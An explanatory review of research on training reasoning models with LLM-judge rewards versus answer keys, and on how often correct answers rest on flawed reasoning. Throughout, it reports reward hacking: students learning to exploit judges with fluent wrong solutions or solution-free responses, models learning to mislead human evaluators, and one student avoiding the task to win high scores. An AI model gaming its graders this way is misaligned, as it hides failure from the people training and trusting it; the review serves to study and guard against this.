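Generating more solutions doesn't get past this limit. Suppose a developer generates N solutions and picks one at random from those the judge accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives that the chance of ending up with a correct solution is the precision multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts at least one. In the example, this chance is 9.5% with one attempt, 19.9% with five and 20.8% with ten, and it never exceeds 20.9%.

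The real precision may be lower, because judges also reject more correct solutions when problems are hard. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without the answer key rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% in the easiest. With T = 0.51 and F still 0.40, the precision would be 12%, hardly better than choosing a solution at random. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so the wrong solutions that the judge accepts also influence what the model writes next.

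## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores?

When a judge accepts a wrong solution during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar ones, which the judge may accept too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward this way without doing the task better. This can also happen with human graders. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

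### How GRPO turns grades into training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares the rewards for a group of solutions to the same problem. For each solution that the model in training, often called the student, has written, it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the text in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero, up to a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities. Some developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

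When the grader only accepts (1) or rejects (0), the advantage depends only on how many solutions in the group it accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of an accepted solution in a group of eight as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the accepted share. The values in the table come from that formula.

| Solutions accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted solution | Advantage of each rejected solution |
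|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong. If the answer key grades them, every solution gets an advantage of 0 and the student learns nothing from the group. If a judge wrongly accepts one of them, that solution gets an advantage of +2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight, and no correct solution is rewarded alongside it.

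On an easy problem, six of the eight solutions might be correct. A judge that accepts those six and one of the wrong ones gives each of the seven +0.35. The wrong solution still gains when it should have lost, but its gain is a seventh as large, and each of the six correct solutions gains the same amount.

### Higher scores without better answers

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used direct preference optimization, rather than GRPO, to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the student's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the results on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems were as follows.

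| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

The change was in the answers as well as the judge. When Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge and tested it on 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the student's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Acceptance also rose among judges that had played no part in the training, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B.

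Using a panel of judges did not help either. Zhou trained a student on a reward that required three judges from different developers to agree, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. By contrast, a student rewarded for matching the answer key gained about three points in accuracy, and the gap between how many answers the judge accepted and how many were correct did not grow.

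Such a large gap is possible only when the student is often wrong. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so the gap can reach 80 points for a student that is right 20% of the time. When Zhou let the student reason at length, it got 76% to 88% of problems right and the gap fell to between 9 and 13 points. With Gemma 3 12B as both student and judge, inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

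In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test with GRPO and let the student models write out their reasoning. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K under eight different judges, none of which saw the answer key. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points at any stage in any of the 12 pairings of student and judge. But the judges' acceptance of the answers to those problems rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table shows five of the 0.5B student's rewards.

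| Reward | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 33% | 32% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 33% | 47%, 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57%, 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% | 9% | 68%, 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62%, 100% |

This student did not measurably improve when trained with the answer key either, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress. But the key did not make it worse, while training with the weaker judges left it almost unable to solve the problems. The 1.5B student gained 5.4 points with the key, with a margin of error of about 4, which shows the kind of improvement a judge's reward can miss.

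A developer watching only the training run could easily have missed the problem. During training, the share of the students' sampled solutions that were correct rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these and found that the students had mostly become more consistent. Their random samples had come to match the answers they already gave when always choosing the most likely next word, and those answers had hardly improved.

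The wrong solutions look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B student correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but then wrote that they add up to 31 instead of 41. The best of the main judges, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted the solution.

Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones before training generally had a smaller rise in the share of wrong solutions they accepted during training, relative to how far that share could have risen. Wang measured this ability by how often a judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one, and found a rank correlation of −0.69 with the relative rise across the 12 pairings. With its acceptance threshold fixed at the start, Qwen2.5 7B still went from accepting 16% of the 0.5B student's wrong solutions to accepting 47%. The other judges ended between 76% and 99%.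 A judge's false-positive rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its rate at the end.

### Which of a judge's flaws a model exploits

A judge may have many flaws, and a student can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu and colleagues tested whether developers can predict which ones these will be. They used 14 kinds of response that contain no solution but that some judges accept, and ran GRPO 36 times on a 1.5B student with seven judges. Their prediction rests on a quantity they call exposure:

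exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × the judge's false-positive rate for it.

Suppose the student writes 256 responses per step. If 3% have a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the student receives about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step. If 1% have a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the student receives about 2.3. The student will probably learn to exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

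Students exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. The flaw they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the flaw the student wrote most often in only 2. The false-positive rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at distinguishing exploited flaws from unexploited ones, but it was much worse at identifying which flaw students exploited first.

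All 12 runs used hard problems, which the student had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Another 12 runs used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, and none of these led to exploitation. An accepted response gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other responses in its group are accepted, which explains this difference well. The exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted empty response got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

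The judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether students would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on the test, yet students exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model its developers made it from scored 93.3%, and students exploited that model in one run of three. A test made of ordinary answers contains few of the odd responses that fool judges in this way. Wang's finding that better judges resist exploitation better does not contradict this, because those students fooled their judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which such a test does contain.

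Patching one flaw may not help much. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule against the flaw that the student had exploited first, the student found another, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

These results depend on fine-tuning the student beforehand to write each kind of empty response occasionally, because the original student almost never wrote any (19 in about 175,000). Three control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw comes to dominate once a student sometimes writes empty responses, but not how often a student would start writing them on its own. Students can start without such fine-tuning, though. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges shown the correct answer can reward responses with no solution in them,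 a weakness they first noticed when a training run collapsed.

The judges in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues also saw the correct answer and only had to compare the student's answer with it. On the student's ordinary answers, the six judges measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%. Even so, giving a judge the correct answer does not make it a safe reward. The weakness comes from having a language model make the comparison. A program that looks for a final answer rejects an empty response.

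A judge without the key can also be fooled by fluent wrong solutions, which students write without any special fine-tuning. In Wang's runs with the 3B judge, about 76% of the 0.5B student's early solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of wrong solutions, so it wrongly accepted roughly 13 of the 64 solutions in each step. Those solutions did not all share one flaw, so the figure isn't strictly an exposure, but it shows how much there was to exploit from the start.

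### When a judge trains as well as the key

A judge without the answer key can also provide a good reward. The best evidence comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 competition problems with GRPO. The judge, which the authors' own company built on a 27-billion-parameter model, read each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was correct, and this probability was used as the reward.

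Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from other models. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct, for example. They compared this judge with the answer key, an ordinary judge of the same size calibrated on the same answers, and rewards decided by a coin flip. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after 100 steps on the full training set and, in separate runs, after 50 steps on hard problems only.

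| Reward | All problems, 100 steps | Hard problems only, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge, same size | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus credit for steps | – | 75.7% |

The coin-flip control matters because Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards. Here the student gained only 0.65 points from random rewards, well within the margin of error, so its improvement under the calibrated judge came from the judge's scores. Training on those scores and training on the answer key gave results 0.1 points apart, with a 95% interval from 1.75 points in the key's favor to 1.5 in the judge's. There was no sign of reward hacking. The judge's average reward stayed slightly below the student's true accuracy throughout.

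Several conditions favored the judge. It was about 15 times the size of the student and scored a correct answer above a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the best pairing in Wang's study. The student was already right on most test problems, which left less room for inflated scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone accepted solution in a group of eight has an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 2.47.

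Calibration may have mattered less than the paper's title suggests. The student trained on scores from the ordinary judge of the same size did almost as well, and the 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. Each reward was also tested in only one training run, and evaluating the same trained model twice could change its score by a point.

The judge did less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the student had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The student trained on the judge's scores improved by 1.9 points, and the one trained with the answer key improved by about 3. The difference was not significant, but the judge's scoring could plausibly explain it. The judge gave the student's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. Its reward, which here included credit for sound steps, averaged 0.73 for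 correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, whereas the key would give 1 and 0.

Combining the answer key with the judge gave the best result on hard problems, but the gain over the key alone was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An answer that matched the key scored 1. For a wrong answer, the judge estimated what share of the steps came before the first error, and the score was half that share. If the double-counting solution has three steps and goes wrong at the third, it scores 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. These partial scores give the student something to learn from when all eight answers in a group are wrong, which happened in 42% to 51% of groups.

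A judge can also write its own answer key. In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the student's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the student's, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version of this reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the student's answer. A student trained on that version did not inflate its scores, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

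This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, a 1.7B judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong became less reliable when it had to commit to an answer first. Solving first prevented a bad reward but did not make Zhou's student more accurate, because the student still had to find better answers. If an answer key already exists, this method uses extra computation to reproduce it with some mistakes.

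### What passes from the grader to the student

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether a knowledgeable grader passes on its knowledge in 814 training runs, using student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The students answered short factual questions from memory. They earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying they didn't know.

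Student models trained with the answer key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or with a judge that saw the key were barely better at answering new questions than those trained without any outside knowledge. The difference was about one corrected answer in a hundred. Students also memorized wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but these errors mostly didn't spread to other questions.

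A judge's tendency to reject answers to one kind of question did carry over to the student. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A judge set to be strict rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student declined to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it had known all the answers before. When the researchers blocked it from saying that it didn't know, 94% of its answers were right, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

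To show that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of a judge's grades and changed only those 12 verdicts. The student declined 5% of the new former-state questions when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The loss barely showed in overall accuracy or in the overall share of declined questions.

Answer keys can do similar damage if the matching is too strict. On one dataset, simple text matching rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to decline 70% of new questions and performed slightly worse than before training. Parser faults like those the blog post and Xin measured therefore matter more in training than in testing, because a developer can regrade saved test answers.

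Yue and Vance also found a reward that needs neither a judge nor an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and, where at least 20 agreed, treated the majority answer as correct. Averaged over six combinations of student and dataset, students trained this way scored within about a point of those trained with the answer key. The method did worse where the student was overconfident, and finding the right cutoff for agreement takes some labeled examples.

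These results may not carry over to mathematics. Nobody can work out the capital of a former state from the question, so learning one such answer helps little with the next. A mathematical method, however, applies to many problems. If a judge keeps accepting double counting, the student could learn to double-count in every problem about overlapping sets. A majority vote would also reinforce that habit if most of the student's solutions double-counted.

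### Side effects on what the reward ignores

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental model that the Indian company Gnani.AI trained on a judge's scores for helpfulness. The model improved on several tests that have answer keys, including gains of 13.2 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. But it lost 24 to 38 points of F1 on extractive questions, which require copying a short answer from a passage.

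F1 measures the overlap between the response and the key. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the response's words that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key's words that are in the response. If the key has two words and the model answers with a twelve-word sentence that includes both, recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29, compared with 1 for the two words alone. This mostly explains the drop in F1. The responses contained the right answer about as often as before, but the model had learned to answer in sentences, which a judge of helpfulness may well score higher. The drop therefore overstates the loss of ability, though answering in sentences is a real failure for software that needs only the answer.

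Other losses were more serious. When asked to translate into English, the model often returned text in the original language. The share of its output in the right script fell from 98.6% before training on the judge to 24.5% after. In another attempt, the developers added a bonus for short reasoning, which the judge could not see. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved.

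Checkable rewards had side effects too. Gnani.AI trained its released model only on such rewards, none of which required an answer in the language of the question. On a test of reading in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%. The model's accuracy on 5,000 competition problems rose from 51% to 86%, but the developers calculated that 94% of that gain came from the model learning to put its final answer in a box more often. A higher score after training on an answer key therefore does not always mean better mathematical ability, and a fair comparison of judge and answer key requires checking formats as well.

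### Judges that reason

Most of the judges above gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons first is safer to use as a reward. They used general requests with no answer key and treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those verdicts, some with reasoning and some without, and then used them as judges in GRPO.

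Students trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them. Their rewards rose close to the maximum of 9, while the scores the large model gave the same responses eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Students trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do far better, because the scores from the large model kept rising too.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B student had learned to avoid the task and write text that judges scored highly. The same student also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a public creative writing test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The large model also scored the student's responses highly, so its scores could not reveal the failure. A program with an answer key would have shown at once that the responses contained no correct answers.

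The experiment also gives reason for caution about the good result with the calibrated judge. The large model's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the student needed that long to find its strategy. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for only 100 steps. Mathematics may offer fewer ways to impress a judge than creative writing does, but nobody has shown that their judge would remain reliable over a long run.

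As with the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, results on a fixed test gave little warning of reward hacking. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the large model almost as closely as the 8B reasoning judge did (0.88 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet training on the 14B judge's scores led to obvious reward hacking, while training on the 8B judge's scores led to a kind that only human readers noticed.

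### What laboratories use as rewards

When a task has a checkable result, laboratories that publish their methods mostly reward that result, such as a matching final answer in mathematics or a passed test in programming. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason, because of reward hacking and cost. Gnani.AI likewise kept its judge-trained model as a research experiment. When correct answers can take too many forms for rules to match, some developers have a language model compare the answer with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues did this in the training run that collapsed.

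Judges are common for essays, advice and other tasks without an answer key. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against a marking scheme, and the newer Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a marking scheme and ranks responses in a tournament. DeepSeek-V4 also grades its own responses with a marking scheme. Neither Kimi's developer nor DeepSeek reports whether its judges' scores are calibrated.

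Combining both kinds of reward in one run requires care because discarding uninformative groups can change the balance between them. Raj and colleagues planned to grade 70% of problems with their judge and 30% with answer checking, in groups of 16 responses. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers are right in 44% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. Their software discarded such groups, which made up 35% to 49% of the answer-checked ones. It discarded none of the judged groups, because the judge ranked the responses in each one. As a result, about 80% of the training signal came from the judge. The developers stopped the run after 30 steps and concluded that they should have chosen problems the model solves about half the time.

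## How often does a right answer rest on wrong reasoning?

Answer checking rewards wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a better parser or a corrected key can't fix this. The rounding solution to the counting problem gets 67, the correct answer, so it earns full marks, and training on those marks makes the model more likely to use the solution's faulty rule. Estimates of how many right answers rest on wrong reasoning run from about 1% to about 90%, mainly because researchers count different things as wrong.

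### Counting every flaw

The highest estimate comes from IneqMath, the test set in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Olympiad medalists wrote 200 new problems for it, so models are unlikely to have seen them. A proof has no short final answer, so the problems instead require one that a grader can check. In some, the model must find the largest constant C for which an inequality such as a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds (here, 2). In the others, it must choose which of six options describes the relation between two expressions.

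One judge compares the final answer with the key. Four others each look for one kind of flaw: generalizing from a few examples, skipping a logical step, using decimals where the argument needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution counts as fully correct only if all five judges pass it.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer, no flaw found | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
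| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Average of all models tested | 43.0% | 5.0% | 88% |

Judge error doesn't explain most of this drop. On 80 solutions with human labels, the final-answer judge made no mistakes, and three of the step judges were right 91% to 96% of the time. The calculation judge was right only 71% of the time, but it marked just 7% of the test solutions as failing.

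More seriously, these flaws may not amount to wrong reasoning. Logical gaps were the most common, appearing in 85% of all solutions, followed by generalizing from examples, in 60%. A solver that finds the right constant and tries a few values has left out the proof, but it may not have said anything false. This is still a failure, because the prompt asked for rigorous steps. But the 88% mostly measures how often these models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed to prove an answer they had found.

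### Counting only errors that matter

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted false statements but not missing proofs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions, none of them multiple-choice, from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. Language models looked for the first false step in all 237 solutions, and physicists separately did the same for 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

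Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only the other two, 1.3% of the 154, lacked a valid argument for their answer.

One of the two questions asked whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still right because both are below 14.

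Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be as high as 5%. The labels are also uncertain. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in only 79% of the solutions that both had checked, and the lead author set the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* gives a figure in between, 6.6%. For each of 150 problems, people wrote a reasoning skeleton, a short list of the assertions a solution needs. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the steps in solutions from 14 models with the skeleton for each problem. Of 996 right answers, 66 scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning, and the paper calls these lucky guesses.

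Some of these right answers may not have been lucky, because a solution can score low even when most of its steps are valid. The score starts from the share of valid steps, then loses up to 3 points if the solution is longer or shorter than the skeleton and up to 5 for an early error. If the skeleton has five steps, a ten-step solution whose only error is in its first step scores 9 − 3 − 5 = 1, even if the solver corrects that error in the next line. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.64 with human scores.

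### Judges that find too many flaws

Most estimates for larger samples rely on a judge. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check right answers from three open models and found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of those answers. Lee and Hockenmaier cite 51.8% for olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions labeled for step errors.

The best check on such judges is a set of 859 right answers examined by both humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two small models trained from Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions. AMC and AIME are US school math competitions, and AIME is harder. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

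| Problems | Right answers examined | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it rejected 93 of the 555 that they considered sound. A judge with these error rates would report flaws in 17% of right answers even if all the reasoning were sound. These false alarms matter little for small models on olympiad problems, where people also find flaws in half the solutions. But if only a few percent of a frontier model's right answers rest on flawed reasoning, most of the flaws the judge reports would be false alarms.

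This is the opposite of the leniency judges show when deciding whether a solution is correct. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Gemini saw the correct answer and was asked to look for errors, logical flaws or imprecise points, which encourages minor objections. Ding and colleagues found that several models also treated minor issues, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors.

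The human figures also depend on how hard the problems are. Suppose unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time and sound reasoning always does. If 60% of solutions to an easy problem are sound, luck accounts for 2 of every 62 right answers, or 3%. If only 2% of solutions to a hard problem are sound, luck accounts for 71% of the right answers. A rate measured on one model and one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another model or set.

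### How unsound reasoning reaches the right answer

Guessing the right answer is easier when there are few possible answers. On IneqMath's multiple-choice problems, always giving the most common answer scores 26%. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a model answering which of five numbers does not round to 65.14. The model wrote that 65.1339999 rounds to "65.13 or 65.14", which makes no sense, and then correctly chose that number.

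Even a large set of possible answers does little to prevent lucky guesses if the model can try many times. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, but at least one of 1,024 blind guesses is right 64% of the time.

Sometimes a solver gets the right answer by assuming, without proof, that a pattern holds in the case the question asks about. One problem asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a triangular array. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out some early rows, noticed a repetition and correctly assumed that it continues, but didn't prove it. Similarly, a solver may divide by a variable without checking that it isn't zero, or assume that an expression is largest when all its variables are equal. These shortcuts give the right answer in many competition problems.

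Errors can also cancel or have no effect on the final answer. A common type of question asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. A solver who gets 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22 still answers 29. In another case, a solver had to undo six applications of a geometric transformation but undid only two. The answer was still right because two applications return every point to where it started, so undoing two has the same effect as undoing six.

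The remaining cause is memory. A model may derive x = −827 and then write the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line with no explanation. Researchers call this a miracle step. Probing experiments suggest that the model then gets the answer separately from its written steps, sometimes because it memorized the problem in training. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't have a full record of the model's training data.

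### Does rewarding answers favor sound reasoning?

The main reply to the objection is that sound reasoning is right more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem about GRPO. For one problem, let s be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, the average advantages are

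sound solutions: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound solutions: −s(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on answers alone makes sound reasoning more common. With s = 0.3, α = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the averages are +1.06 and −0.46. But an unsound solution that happens to be right gets +1.16, exactly as much as a sound one that is right. Training discourages unsound reasoning only because most of it fails.

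The condition also has to hold for each problem separately, because GRPO compares only solutions to the same problem. It can fail with the rounding rule, which gives the right count for five of every six upper limits, or 83%. Suppose a model uses the rule half the time and otherwise uses the sound method, which gives the right answer 90% of the time and fails only through slips in arithmetic.

| Upper limit | Sound method right | Rounding rule right | Average advantage of the sound method |
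|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works (5 of 6 cases) | 90% | 100% | −0.23 |
| The rule fails (1 of 6 cases) | 90% | 0% | +0.90 |

Over six such problems, the sound method's average advantage is about −0.04, so training slightly favors the rounding rule even though the rule is right less often. The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences on problems that nearly every solution gets right. Without that division, the sound method would have the higher average advantage. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning.

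Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Models trained on answer keys do better than their untrained versions on one attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that trained models lose ground on borderline problems, where a model can settle on a common wrong approach during training before it has sampled a rare correct one.

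Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained model catches up partly by luck. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, which requires a correct answer and a judge's approval of the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT). By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the untrained one on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The two models showed little or no difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model soon found sound solutions. The same was true on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

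The AIME 2025 result is the most persuasive because the problems came out after the untrained model's training data ended. But the judge was the small R1-distill model, and Taşaltı and colleagues later found that it accepted solutions just as often after they changed a number in the middle. The researchers had the judge read each solution several times and checked some verdicts by hand. Repeated readings don't remove an error the judge makes every time, so the lead may partly reflect more polished writing.

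Ding and colleagues found less improvement. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that rested on flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns sound solutions as a share of all solutions. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while that share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 14% to 42% of all solutions, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 6% to 18%.

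The same experiments suggest that lucky solutions help early in training, when the model can rarely produce sound ones, but do harm later. Penalizing them slowed gains at first but led to higher final accuracy on AIME 2024.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that answer-only training reduced visible errors in a very small model's reasoning steps on GSM8K. They warn that steps without visible errors may not form a valid argument. Their evidence is weak either way, because the judge that classified the errors agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time.

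The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. They cut the model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They also tested whether another model could work out an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

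After answer-only training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 17 it gave another reader less of what they needed to reach the answer. On tasks where both measures were low after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The reasoning on those tasks wasn't necessarily wrong, but the model didn't need it, so rewarding the answer did little to shape the steps. Training first on 64 worked examples from a stronger model largely fixed this in the eight tasks tested.

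### What changes when the reward covers the reasoning

The two small models whose solutions people examined came from an experiment that compared two rewards. One model was rewarded for matching the answer key, and the other was rewarded according to a score from 0 to 10. A grading model gave each solution that score, using a marking scheme for the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, which gave points for justifying each step but none for following a particular method. Gemini also scored the examples used to train the grading model.

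On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini approved. The model trained on the answer key solved 26.7% of the problems (8), and the one trained on marking schemes solved 62.6% (about 19).

The kinds of flaw in right answers changed too:

| Flaw | Trained on the answer key | Trained on marking schemes |
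|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition, such as a possible zero denominator | 232 | 113 |
| Relying on an unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors probably increased because the solutions became longer and often included extra checks, which gave the model more chances to slip.

Gemini helped to create the reward and then judged the results, but the human labels suggest that the model trained on marking schemes did not simply learn to write solutions that Gemini would approve. Gemini approved 83% of the sound solutions from that model and 84% of those from the answer-trained model. Even a small error rate can still matter over 1,024 attempts. If a model reaches the right answer by luck 20 times and Gemini wrongly approves 3% of such solutions, the chance that it approves at least one is 46%. These errors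 probably helped the answer-trained model more, because it wrote more flawed solutions, so the real difference between the models may be larger than reported.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding reasoning can reduce how often a small model reaches right answers through wrong reasoning. It doesn't show that training on the answer key made the model's reasoning worse than it was before.

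### When a lucky answer matters

In teaching, a right answer reached by faulty reasoning can do more harm than a wrong answer, because it gives the student no reason to doubt the method. A proof consists entirely of its argument, so even a missing step matters, and IneqMath's strict standard is the right one for proofs.

Whether a solver reached the right answer by luck matters less to someone who needs only a number and can check it independently. If substitution confirms that x = 2 solves an equation, it makes no difference how the solver found it.

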